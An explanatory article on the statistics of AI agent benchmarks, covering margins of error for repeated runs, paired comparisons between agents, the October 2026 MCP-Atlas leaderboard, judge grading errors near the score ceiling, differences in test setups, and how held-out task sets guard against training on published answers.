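Keeping all of a task's runs together prevents extra runs from counting as extra tasks. In a pilot for *ClawsBench*, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.48. At that correlation, five runs of one task give about as much information about the average as 1.7 runs of separate tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which used 15 tasks with five runs each, reports that margins of error calculated over individual runs are typically too narrow by a factor of about 1.5.

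A different margin of error applies if the question is only how much the score would change on a rerun of the same tasks. Nguyen ran a small coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks, then did the same again. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs the first time and 97 the second. Across all eight runs, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could contribute to the variation. Nguyen estimates a standard error of 1.0 point for a rerun of the same tasks, compared with about 3.0 points for new tasks of the same kind under Milletarì and Kundu's formula. *BC-Bench* reports only the margin for rerunning the same tasks and states clearly that it applies to a fixed set of tasks.

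### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents being compared usually attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. A paired comparison accounts for this because it uses only the tasks on which their results differ.

Suppose one agent solves 400 of 500 tasks and another solves 390. If their results differ on only 20 tasks, the first agent solved 15 of those and the second solved 5. If the agents were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 3 to 4% of the time. If their results instead differ on 100 tasks, the split is 55 to 45, which could easily happen by chance. The two-point lead is therefore fairly good evidence that the first agent is better if they differ on 20 tasks, but weak evidence if they differ on 100.

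*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to the tasks an agent solves in every run. This can reveal a change in reliability even when the average score stays the same.

Readers also need to know which sources of variation the standard error of a difference includes. On ThinkingBox's hotel tasks, training raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 9.3 points, and Milletarì and Kundu give a standard error of 1.1. Their published figures show that variation between runs alone would produce a standard error of that size. The result is therefore strong evidence of improvement on these 104 tasks, but the gain on other hotel tasks is less certain.

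### The MCP-Atlas leaderboard in October 2026

In late October 2026, the Scale AI leaderboard for MCP-Atlas had these models at the top:

| Model | Pass rate | 95% margin | Points behind first | Margin on that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | ±1.95 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | ±2.05 | 0.9 | ±2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | ±2.10 | 2.3 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 84.5% | ±2.25 | 3.6 | ±3.0 |
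| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% | ±2.15 | 3.9 | ±2.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | ±2.30 | 4.5 | ±3.0 |

The last column combines the two models' margins as if the models had attempted different tasks. A paired comparison would probably give smaller margins, but it requires each model's result on each task.

Scale AI ranks a model below another only if their ranges don't overlap, so the first five models tie for first place. This rule is stricter than necessary, because two ranges can overlap slightly even when the gap between the scores is larger than the margin of error for that gap. Muse Spark 1.1 leads Qwen3.8-2.4T and GLM 5.3 by more than that margin, so on sampling error alone it is ahead of both, but it is not clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.

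In addition to sampling error, the choice of judge can move a score by a few points, so it would be reasonable to treat the first five or six models as roughly level. The 18-point gap between Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 (69.8%) is far too large for either kind of error to explain.

The leaderboard also had no result for two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, although both appeared on Scale AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks that month.

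### Scores near the ceiling

As on GAIA, grading mistakes matter more as scores rise. Suppose the MCP-Atlas judge wrongly fails 5% of correct answers and never passes a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 40.2%, and about 21 of its 598 failures would be the judge's mistakes. For the leader, Muse Spark 1.1, about 46 of 119 failures would be mistakes, or nearly two in five. A perfect agent would score 95%, so Muse Spark 1.1 would be about seven points from the highest possible score instead of twelve.

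The true rate of wrong failures is unknown, because the July 2026 validity audit didn't count them separately for MCP-Atlas.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering, Scale AI lists the top three models at 99.4%, 99.2% and 99.1%, each with a margin of error of at least 0.4 points. On a harder version, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0% and the next two models about 92%, so the models do differ, at least on the harder tasks, despite nearly tying on the full set. MCP-Atlas isn't saturated in this sense, but its top scores are now so close that correcting faulty claims may improve the ranking more than adding tasks would.

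### Scores from different setups

A margin of error accounts only for chance variation, not for differences in how people ran the test. Claude Opus 4.5's published MCP-Atlas score rose by 7.5 points in the April 2026 re-scoring, more than twice its margin of error.

Model developers also publish their own MCP-Atlas scores. According to LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, Moonshot AI reported 84.2% for Kimi K3, compared with 82.3% on Scale AI's leaderboard. Moonshot used only the 500 public tasks and limited the model to 100 turns instead of 100 tool calls. Another developer used a Claude model as the judge.

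*OpenForgeRL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents, reports MCP-Atlas scores on only 89 of the public tasks, because the default setup lacks the servers for the rest. It used the same tasks, harness and judge for every model, so readers can compare the models with one another. The scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard, because the missing tasks need servers with credentials or specially loaded data and may differ in difficulty. With 89 tasks, the margin of error is also about 10 points at a score of 50%.

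### What a held-out task set protects

The published half of MCP-Atlas includes the requests, claims and reference solutions, so a developer could train a model on the answers, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Held-out tasks reduce this risk and can help reveal such training, since a model that had learned the public answers should do unusually well on the public half compared with the held-out tasks.

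Bandi and colleagues found gaps between the public and private halves ranging from −0.8 to +9.6 points. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher on the public tasks, Google's 5.2 and Anthropic's 4.8. An easier public half could explain why nearly every model has a gap, but not by itself why the gap varies by developer.

Training on the published answers doesn't fully explain the gaps either. OpenAI's o3 Pro has a gap of 8.6 points, but it is older than the public release. Scale AI's announcement of that release, *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*, already lists a result for the model, apparently under the name o3. Models from one developer may simply be good at similar tasks. Bandi and colleagues sensibly treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of leaked answers.

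The protection is also incomplete because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives the private requests during testing, though not the claims. Scale AI generally features a model on its leaderboards only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts. But the MCP-Atlas leaderboard lists several generations of models from the same developers, so it is unclear how this rule applies there.

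The main score also combines the public and private halves. Ranking models on the private tasks alone would protect better against leaked answers, but the margin of error for the top models would grow from about 2 points to nearly 3. If every task were private, outsiders could not check the claims or test the judge the way Zhang and colleagues did with the public half.
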